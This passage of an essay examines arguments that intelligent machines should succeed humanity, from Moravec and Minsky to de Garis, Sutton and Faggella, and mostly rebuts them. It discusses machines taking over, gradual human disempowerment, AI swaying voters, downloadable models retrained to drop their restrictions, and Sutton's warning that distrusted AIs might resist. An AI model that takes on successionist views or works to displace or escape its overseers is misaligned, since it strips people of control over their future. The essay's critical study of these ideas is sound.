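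He extended the promise to the dead. Minds "somewhere intermediate between Sherlock Holmes and God" would reconstruct them from clues spread across the solar system. This is much more doubtful than recording the living. In a discussion of weather control on the same list, Moravec himself had explained that tiny initial differences in chaotic systems grow until long-range prediction is impossible. Working backwards to a particular person's thoughts would need similarly precise evidence. Some of that evidence left Earth long ago as light, and machines travelling slower than light could never catch it.

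Platt remarked that, by this logic, the present world might be a simulation too, and Moravec agreed. He reasoned that machines would re-create the past many times, while the original happened at most once. If there were 999 re-creations, a person would have one chance in a thousand of living in the original. He called the chance that things are as they seem "essentially negligible". The calculation assumes that machines make these copies and that the people in them are conscious, both of which are in doubt. If he was right, the machines have probably already taken over, and it is too late for any pension or police clause to prevent it.

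Re-creation might not be kind either. Moravec expected history to recur in faithful versions, artistic variations and complete fictions, "with all their living, feeling inhabitants". A faithful version of the fourteenth century would include the Black Death, and its victims would suffer as the original ones did every time their hosts ran it. They would have no vote or legal protection, and they would exist because someone else found them interesting. Their situation would be closer to Vinge's fear of minds kept in existence to be used than to the comfortable retirement Moravec had planned for the same people.

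### Would the plan work on Earth?

Even without an attack from space, people might slowly lose control of the arrangement. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made the general case for this danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people influence the economy, the state and culture partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without them. As AI takes over the work, the systems stop needing people and the explicit controls weaken too, even if no machine rebels. The following comparison applies their argument to Moravec's plan.

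| System | Why it needs people today | What Moravec's plan would leave them |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies need workers as well as customers | Money to spend, which comes from taxes |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | The vote, and laws built into companies |
| Culture | People make it and pass it on | A choice among products that companies design |

Moravec would keep the explicit controls but give up almost all the dependence that supports them. The controls that remain are also closely linked. People can spend only what the state collects for them, the state collects what voters demand, and voters form their opinions in a culture that companies largely produce. If companies gained enough influence over opinion, they could get their own taxes lowered, and people would then have less money with which to influence the companies.

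The Gulf states that Moravec admired illustrate the political risk. Their governments live mainly on oil and do not depend on taxing their citizens' work. They look after those citizens well, but hereditary rulers hold most of the power. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to teach, police and defend the country. Moravec's voters would not have that leverage, so they would need strong institutions before the robots arrived.

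His best answer would be the built-in laws, which are meant to make companies look after people whether or not they need them. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, makes a similar proposal that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey a broad set of laws and refuse illegal orders from the people they work for. The law would place duties directly on the agents. Earlier scholars had mostly imagined translating a few rules into computer code, but current AI systems can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them. This improves on Moravec's simple conditioning modules, because an agent that understands what a law is for can reject a plan that follows only its wording. But it may not do so reliably, because an agent can understand a law without being motivated to follow it.

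Machines that refused illegal orders would also restore a check on power that Moravec's plan leaves out. A ruler who wants to seize power today needs officials and soldiers to go along with it, and some of them may refuse. Machines that obeyed any command would remove this obstacle. But law-following machines would also obey a properly passed law that abolished the pension, so the protection depends on the laws, and therefore on voters whom the machines might influence.

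The proposal also does nothing about agents that lack the rule. Moravec expected lawless machines to appear in remote space, after Earth's companies had spent decades learning to police themselves. Developers already publish capable AI models for anyone to download, much as Witham feared, and users can retrain them to drop their restrictions. Law-abiding agents would therefore have to cope with lawless ones on the same networks from the start.

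## Why did some of them think machines should succeed humanity?

Moravec expected the pension and built-in laws he proposed to protect people only for a time, but he did not think it would be a tragedy when that protection ended. When Platt spoke of the machines bringing about humanity's demise, Moravec replied that he did not consider it a demise. Minsky also looked forward to machines that would outgrow people, and in 2026 a small number of prominent technologists take a similar view. They give several arguments for it, and a person could accept any one and reject the others.

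### The argument from children

Moravec told Platt that robots would be "a continuation of us" and would not mean our extinction any more than a new generation means the extinction of its parents.

1. When parents die and their children carry on, humanity does not become extinct, because the children inherit what their parents had to pass on.
2. Intelligent machines will inherit what people have to pass on, because they will learn their knowledge, goals and methods from human beings.
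3. So if machines replace people, humanity will not have become extinct.

The second step relied on Moravec's view that the culture parents pass on matters far more than their genes, since machines would inherit only the culture. He once remarked that he had "no loyalty to DNA", and the poet and novelist Brad Leithauser used the remark as the title of his 1989 *New Yorker* review of *Mind Children*. Leithauser quoted a passage in which Moravec called people "uncomfortable halfbreeds", part biology and part culture, whose biological traits no longer suited what their minds had invented.

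Leithauser found the book thought-provoking on every page, but he doubted that human culture would survive the move into machines. He argued that people can still respond to *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* because they share earlier people's uncertainty and helplessness in the face of death. Minds that never died would make extraordinary art, but much of what people now revere would "suffer in translation". He suggested that humans might make themselves extinct by becoming immortal.

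Modern audiences enjoy Greek tragedy without believing in the Greek gods, so a machine could probably understand *Hamlet* quite well. Leithauser's worry is more serious if he meant that the play would no longer matter to anyone. Machines that understood human culture but cared about none of it would do little to continue humanity.

He also noticed that Moravec had proposed calling a robot's success messages "pleasure" and its danger messages "pain", and then dropped the quotation marks, as if a robot's pain were the same as a person's. If robots feel nothing, they might preserve human culture only as a library does. Moravec's answer was his belief that the right pattern is a mind in any material, but this makes the argument from children depend on that disputed belief too.

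The comparison is also misleading because parents die whether or not they have children, whereas machines would displace people who could otherwise have lived on and had descendants of their own. A closer comparison would be a couple who adopt a son, only for him to take over the house and leave their other children with nowhere to live.

Moravec himself made a harsher comparison in *Robot*. When a land bridge joined the Americas, he wrote, mammals from the north wiped out almost all the marsupials of the south within a few thousand years, and superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Bill Joy quoted this passage in his April 2000 *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. The northern mammals were not the marsupials' children, and Joy concluded that robots would in no sense be humanity's children either. He also doubted that people who moved into machines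 would still be human.

Moravec had told Platt that people were much more likely to be resurrected by robots than by their biological children. That would be an advantage if machines could reconstruct the dead at all, but a person's own children lose their future now.

Parents have some reason to expect that their children will share their values, because children have the same kind of brain and body and spend years depending on other people. Platt thought that machines should likewise keep many human priorities, since they would develop from human programming as a child grows from its parents' DNA. But evolution took millions of years to build the fear of pain and the need for company that every child gets from DNA, and engineers would have to put the equivalent into each machine. Moravec's machines in space would also have evolving constitutions, which would keep human values only where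 these helped the machines to spread.

Consent is another problem with comparing these machines to children. People don't need their neighbours' permission to have a child, because the child will not replace the neighbours. But a few companies would build the mind children, and everybody would have to make way for them. Moravec relied on people's choices in the market, but a customer who buys a cleaning robot has not agreed to who should inherit the Earth, and people who refused every upgrade would lose their place along with the customers.

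### The rolling boulder

Moravec did not really think people had a choice. He told Platt that he and others like him might have a little influence, but were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". He said progress is "inflicted on people", just as natural evolution is. This is hard to reconcile with his picture of willing customers, since people cannot freely choose something that is inflicted on them.

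The argument from inevitability goes like this.

1. Technology evolves by selection, as species do, and nobody can stop it.
2. It is evolving towards machines that will surpass and displace people.
3. So machines will displace people, whatever anyone wants.
4. So people should welcome it.

The fourth step does not follow. Everyone is going to die, but people still see doctors, because it matters when and how they die. The first step is also hard to reconcile with Moravec's wish that people take care over the machines' laws, which makes sense only if people can influence what happens.

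Joy rejected the first step because he feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Their products might copy themselves, so the harm from a single accident or malicious act could spread without limit. These technologies would also mostly need knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. His remedy was "relinquishment", or giving up certain kinds of research altogether. He took encouragement from the American decision to abandon biological weapons.

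Moravec told Platt that reversing the evolution of technology would cause an even bigger disaster, because most people would starve. That is a good reason to keep tractors and fertiliser, but Joy wanted to stop particular lines of research, and stopping work on superhuman robots would not cause hunger. Vinge's argument from competition is the more serious objection to Joy. No government has relinquished AI research in the twenty-six years since Joy's essay, so Moravec's prediction has held up better than Joy's proposal. But the fact that governments have continued the research does not show that the result is good.

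### A planet that will not last

Moravec also argued that people could not stay as they were even if they stopped the machines. He told Platt that sooner or later "something big will come along that we cannot deal with", and gave as examples the huge climatic shifts of the ice ages, an unstable sun, incurable diseases, and a large meteor or comet.

1. Sooner or later, a catastrophe will kill all biological human beings.
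2. Minds in machines could survive it.
3. So people should change themselves fundamentally while they can.

The first step is true if "sooner or later" can mean a billion years, by which time the sun will have made the Earth too hot for life. The argument is urgent only if the danger is close. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, and has come through several ice ages. If natural disasters had had even one chance in a thousand of wiping out the species in each century, its chance of lasting this long would have been

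0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05, or about 5 percent.

The true risk is therefore probably lower, although the inference is not conclusive, because a species that had died out would have nobody left to do the calculation. But Moravec thought it at least 50 percent probable that machines would take over the Earth after a few generations, as he projected. A person who wanted to avoid extinction would be foolish to accept this larger danger to escape the smaller one.

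War and engineered diseases make the near future more dangerous than the distant past, but so do superhuman machines. The argument supports only moving people into machines, not replacing them, because if machines replace people and then survive an asteroid, the people still have not survived. Engineers could also deflect an asteroid with much less capable machines.

Another argument was that people no longer suit the world they have made. Moravec told Platt that evolution had fitted people for life in villages of up to 200 friends and relatives, but they now lived among millions of strangers and worked at unnatural tasks, like animals trained for the circus. He proposed that people speed up their own evolution and build "robot children" suited to the new conditions.

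People could instead change the conditions, and Moravec had described how. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he wrote that people's tribal past had prepared them well for "lives as idle rich". Hunter-gatherers in a good climate could feed themselves for several days with an afternoon of fishing or berry-picking, and spend the rest of their time resting or with their children. If robots did all the work, a Stone Age brain would suit that world better than it suits an office. His plan for a pension from birth therefore removes one of his reasons for replacing people.

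Moravec also had a less practical reason. He asked Platt whether people really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", and thought that they had already played out most of the interesting scenarios. But each generation meets those scenarios for the first time. A woman who falls in love at twenty does not find it stale just because her grandmother also fell in love. Only someone watching all the generations from outside could complain of the repetition.

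### Minsky on growth, and on racism

Minsky had his own reason for not minding if machines succeeded humanity. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, he wrote that people tend to see themselves as the final product of evolution, although they are still evolving. He thought they were now evolving faster than ever, through a new kind of "unnatural selection" that can use explicit plans and pass on what individuals have learned. Because he thought humanity had always been turning into something else, he saw no point in dividing the future between "us" and "them".

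People and machines can still be different even though there may be no exact moment at which a person who replaces her brain piece by piece becomes a machine. Day turns into night without an exact moment too, and people can tell noon from midnight. Minsky's reasoning also applies only to people who change. A company that builds a mind from scratch has not extended anybody's life, and the people who never changed are still human.

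Minsky had a second argument, which does not need any human being to survive.

1. What matters most is that intelligence and knowledge keep growing.
2. Human brains are close to their limits, while machines can go on improving.
3. So people should devote themselves to making minds better than their own.

For the first step, Minsky criticised traditional ethics for treating individuals as the only things of value. He thought people should also consider the rights and roles of larger beings, such as cultures and the sciences, and be wary of any that resisted further growth. If a science has value of its own, it may not matter who does it. For the second step, he saw no sign of people getting smarter. He doubted that Einstein was a better scientist than Archimedes, or that any recent playwright had surpassed Shakespeare.

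When Horgan spent a day with Minsky in May 1993, he asked what frontiers would be left if scientists ever completed a theory of the mind. Minsky answered that people would soon create machines able to surpass them as scientists. Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science. "You're a racist, in other words," Minsky replied. Horgan looked for irony in his face and found none. Minsky added that the important thing was to grow and "not to remain in our own present stupid state", and called human beings "dressed up chimpanzees".

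His charge of racism makes sense as an analogy. A racist thinks less of a person's work because of that person's ancestry, which has nothing to do with the quality of the work. If a machine proves a theorem, the proof is no worse because the machine is made of silicon. Minsky could add that people once defended many cruel exclusions by saying that the excluded were not really "us".

But Horgan had asked what people would have left to do, not whether machine science would be worse. His question was close to Moravec's own dread of being left out. Minsky told Horgan that he treasured the feeling of being unable to do something, because learning was so thrilling. He could hardly get that thrill from a machine's learning. When Horgan asked what machine scientists might be interested in, Minsky suggested half-heartedly that they might try to understand themselves.

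Racism also wrongs people who exist. If conscious machines existed, mistreating them for being made of silicon might well be a similar wrong. But declining to build a successor doesn't mistreat anyone, and neither does wanting one's grandchildren to have a future. A small nation can hope its language will survive without despising other nations.

Joseph Weizenbaum, another MIT computer scientist, thought the danger came from the opposite direction. According to Platt, he complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum had left Nazi Germany as a Jewish boy, so he probably did not make the comparison lightly. Platt did not give Weizenbaum's reasons, and in one respect the comparison is grossly unfair, because Moravec hated nobody and wanted everyone to have a pension. Another reviewer, Poovan Murugesan, accused Moravec only of "irresponsible optimism". Vinge told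 Platt that Moravec went further than even the most extreme of the other optimists, but quickly added that he meant this as praise.

Even so, Moravec and Minsky both ranked minds by ability and were content for the lower to give way to the higher. Moravec's planned book referred to "Earth's small-minded biological natives", and Minsky talked about chimpanzees. This part of their thinking comes closest to what Weizenbaum feared. It also weakens Minsky's charge against Horgan, since ranking kinds of being was supposed to be the racist's mistake. They could reply that a parent may gladly admit that her child is cleverer, but parents don't usually conclude that this makes them dispensable.

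### De Garis expects a war

Moravec and Minsky paid little attention to what people who disagreed with them might do. Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains in Japan, the United States and China, thought that a conflict over whether to build godlike machines would kill billions. He called these machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and was already writing about the conflict by 1989. The second version of his book *The Artilect War* is dated 2001, and a publisher released the book in 2005. He summarized it in a paper of the same name for a conference on artificial general intelligence (de Garis 2008).

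De Garis expected people to split into "Cosmists", who would build artilects, "Terrans", who would oppose them, and "Cyborgs", who would add machinery to their own brains to become artilects. The Cosmists' reasons include several that Moravec had given. They would find human concerns pathetic beside a universe of a trillion trillion stars, and would regard humanity as a stepping stone to a higher form of being. They would also think that curiosity, profit and military rivalry made artilects impossible to stop. He described Cosmism as a "scientist's religion" that would satisfy religious impulses in people who had given up religion.

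The Terrans would answer that Cosmists were supremely selfish, because they would be gambling with everybody's life. Artilects might come to see people as pests. De Garis thought nobody could rule this out, because engineers would have to evolve such complex machines instead of designing them, and so could not predict their behaviour.

This would put the Terrans under pressure to attack before artilects or advanced Cyborgs existed, because after that they would lose any fight. They might decide that killing a few million Cosmists was justified if it saved billions of people. The Cosmists would understand this and arm themselves in advance, which would frighten the Terrans further. De Garis dated the war to the second half of this century.

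Some Cyborgs hoped to avoid the conflict by turning everybody into artilects, which is close to what Moravec offered. De Garis thought that it would have the opposite effect. He estimated that a brain processes 10^16 bits a second and that a hand-held artilect could process 10^40, so the artilect would be

10^40 ÷ 10^16 = 10^24, or a trillion trillion, times as fast.

A person who connected her brain to such a device would be almost entirely machine, and Terrans would see little difference between her and an artilect. Seeing more and more Cyborgs in daily life would lead Terrans to attack sooner. If de Garis is right, uploading could put people in danger from other people before the machines became dangerous.

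His death toll is a weak extrapolation. He noted that the Napoleonic Wars killed about a million people, the First World War 20 million and the Second 50 to 100 million, and extended the trend to billions. Three wars are too few to establish a reliable trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. But the argument for an early strike does not depend on the trend. Strategists worried about the same pressure to strike first during the Cold War, when mutual fear of retaliation may have helped to prevent an attack. The Terrans would have less reason to hold back, because they would expect to lose everything if they waited.

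De Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would wipe it out. The vote generally fell somewhere between 60–40 and 40–60. People who attend talks about godlike machines are hardly typical of the public, but even they were far from agreeing to build them. De Garis admitted that he was highly ambivalent. In 2000 he said on television that he would die peacefully in his bed but feared that the war would destroy his grandchildren. In early 2008 he was starting a four-year project in China to build an artificial brain from 15,000 evolved modules.

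Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, saw a likeness between de Garis's scenario and Moravec's, in which the machines and their friends leave the Earth to those who want to stay human. De Garis had considered moving the Cosmists to a distant planet, but thought the Terrans might refuse because the artilects could come back. Moravec also expected the machines to come back, and relied on their goodwill towards the people they found. An old version of Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis* counts Joy among the Terrans, although Joy wanted people to give up dangerous research voluntarily and never proposed killing anybody.

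### Sutton's four steps

The best-known advocate of succession in 2026 is Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, Garrison Lovely traces Sutton's view to a 2015 talk. There, Sutton asked the audience to suppose that everything failed and AI killed everyone, then asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the last form of intelligent life. In July 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

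He set out his reasons in a 2025 interview (Patel, *Richard Sutton*).

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole and can decide how the world should go.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession, either by AI or by people augmented with AI, is inevitable. His argument is more careful than Moravec's boulder because a critic can see which steps to dispute. The first step is true, but countries can agree to forbid something while disagreeing about most other things, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited nuclear tests. The fourth step is doubtful among human beings, since the most intelligent people rarely run the country. It is more plausible when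 the gap in intelligence is as wide as the one between people and chimpanzees.

Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, accepted all four steps but pointed out that they allow very different futures, some of them terrible. Sutton agreed, but encouraged people to think positively anyway. He said that, from the point of view of the universe, dust had given rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and life was now giving rise to designed beings. He thought people should be proud of this. But the universe has no point of view, and the change might remove the people he wanted to feel proud.

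Sutton said an important difference between having children and designing AIs is that parents can make intelligent beings without understanding how intelligence works, while designers will understand what they have made. Designers might understand the AI he hopes to build, but developers of the leading systems of 2026 train them on huge amounts of data and often cannot explain why the systems behave as they do.

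Sutton told Patel that it was "our choice" whether machines would count as humanity's offspring. People could see the machines as their children and celebrate their achievements, or see them as strangers and be horrified. Moravec had treated kinship as a fact about where the machines came from. If kinship is a choice, it cannot reassure anyone, because people could also choose to regard a conqueror as their child.

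Patel objected that even kinship would not be enough. The Nazis were human, he said, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be right to worry about handing over power. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over the world, which he thought was in a "pretty bad" state. Patel replied that someone in Russia in the 1900s might have wanted change without wanting the Bolshevik Revolution. He suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children, by giving them sound values without trying to plan their lives.

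Sutton doubted that there are values everyone can agree on, but accepted the comparison with bringing up children. He also uses it to argue against strict control in IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, where he says that AIs should learn human values as children do, from people who treat them with trust. He warns that treating them as enemies could produce systems that resist. Moravec, by contrast, planned to build companies that enjoy their bondage. Sutton's approach may be a kinder way to treat a conscious machine, but good treatment works on children partly because they are born with a need for affection.

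Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary. This conflicts with his four steps, as Moravec's market conflicted with his boulder. If succession will happen whatever people choose, their agreement makes no difference. Sutton could mean only that no one should force individuals to merge with machines or die for them. Most people would want that promise, but they would still have no say in whether machines came to rule.

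Sutton is working to advance AI himself. At a conference in Edmonton in May 2025, he urged people to approach AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" and opposed regulation based on fear, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. In July 2026 he left game programmer John Carmack's company to found his own laboratory. He wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026).

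### Other advocates, and their opponents

Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly told Elon Musk in the mid-2010s that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and called him a "speciesist" for wanting to protect humans from it. Minsky had made the same accusation with the word "racist", and it can be answered in the same way. David A. Price of the *Wall Street Journal* called people with this outlook the "cheerful apocalyptics". According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he was used to optimists who thought AI was controllable and doomers who wanted to pause it, and was surprised to meet people who did not see why others were worried.

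Daniel Faggella hosts a podcast on how to define and create a "worthy successor" to humanity, which implies that many possible successors would be unworthy. Sigal Samuel of Vox heard him speak at a symposium in New York. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, she writes that he compared consciousness to a flame that humanity carries like a torch. If AI could carry the flame much further, he suggested, people should not tie all their moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes".

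Faggella's argument is better than Minsky's because it values experience and does not treat growth as good in itself. But it depends on knowing that the machines are conscious, and nobody has a test that could show this, since a machine trained on human writing can talk about feelings whether or not it has any. If machines replaced people and felt nothing, the experience Faggella values would be lost, and nobody would be left to notice. A cautious person who shared Faggella's values would therefore want people to remain at least until the question was settled.

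Jan Kulveit, whose work on gradual disempowerment describes how people might lose control by small steps, opposes the movement. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he tries to explain its appeal. Thinking about the risks of AI is painful, so he expects people to adopt ideologies that relieve the pain by presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This describes Minsky, the Cosmists and Sutton fairly well. But a comforting belief can still be true, and the explanation fits Moravec less well. He was already arguing for succession in the 1970s, when his robot could barely cross a room and AI gave people little cause for distress.

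David Shapiro, a writer who says he used to believe in succession, still finds the arguments for it compelling but has turned against them. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), he summarises Faggella's view as a moral duty to give rise to a superior species "and then step aside". He grants that there is no scientific reason why human beings must always be superior to machines. He can grant this and still oppose succession, because admitting that someone else is superior doesn't oblige a person to make way for them.

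Samuel also discussed successionism with Sean Illing on a Vox podcast, and they connected it with older religious ideas about salvation and transcendence. Moravec himself had told Platt that his ideas about resurrection were in some ways not so different from those of early theologians. But salvation normally means that the believer is saved, whereas Faggella's successor would carry on the flame after the people were gone.

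### Is there still a place for people inside the machines?

Moravec and Minsky offered their readers a part in the future, at least for a while. Present-day advocates are less definite about this. Sutton's four steps lead to AI "or" augmented humans, and he does not say which he expects. In a 2022 talk, he said the goal of his field was to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence (Amii, *Richard Sutton keynote AI Week 2022*). He mentions becoming such a being only in parentheses and does not say how or when it would happen.

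Others still promise uploading outright. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner party whose host congratulated his guests, who all worked in AI, on being the last generation that would have to think about having children biologically. He said they could upload their minds instead. Moravec's mind children were descendants who would carry on after their parents, whereas the host expected to carry on himself and so had no need of descendants.

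Some people who build AI expect neither uploading nor a successor to be proud of. In *Handing over humanity* (November 2026), Teslo described a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who thought humanity would permanently lose control to a superintelligence that he hoped would be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo, who opposes this attitude, found it common in San Francisco. The employee shared Moravec's sense that the outcome was inevitable, but not his enthusiasm for it. People would stay alive and human, as they would have with the pension Moravec proposed, but they would lose the vote he wanted them to keep.
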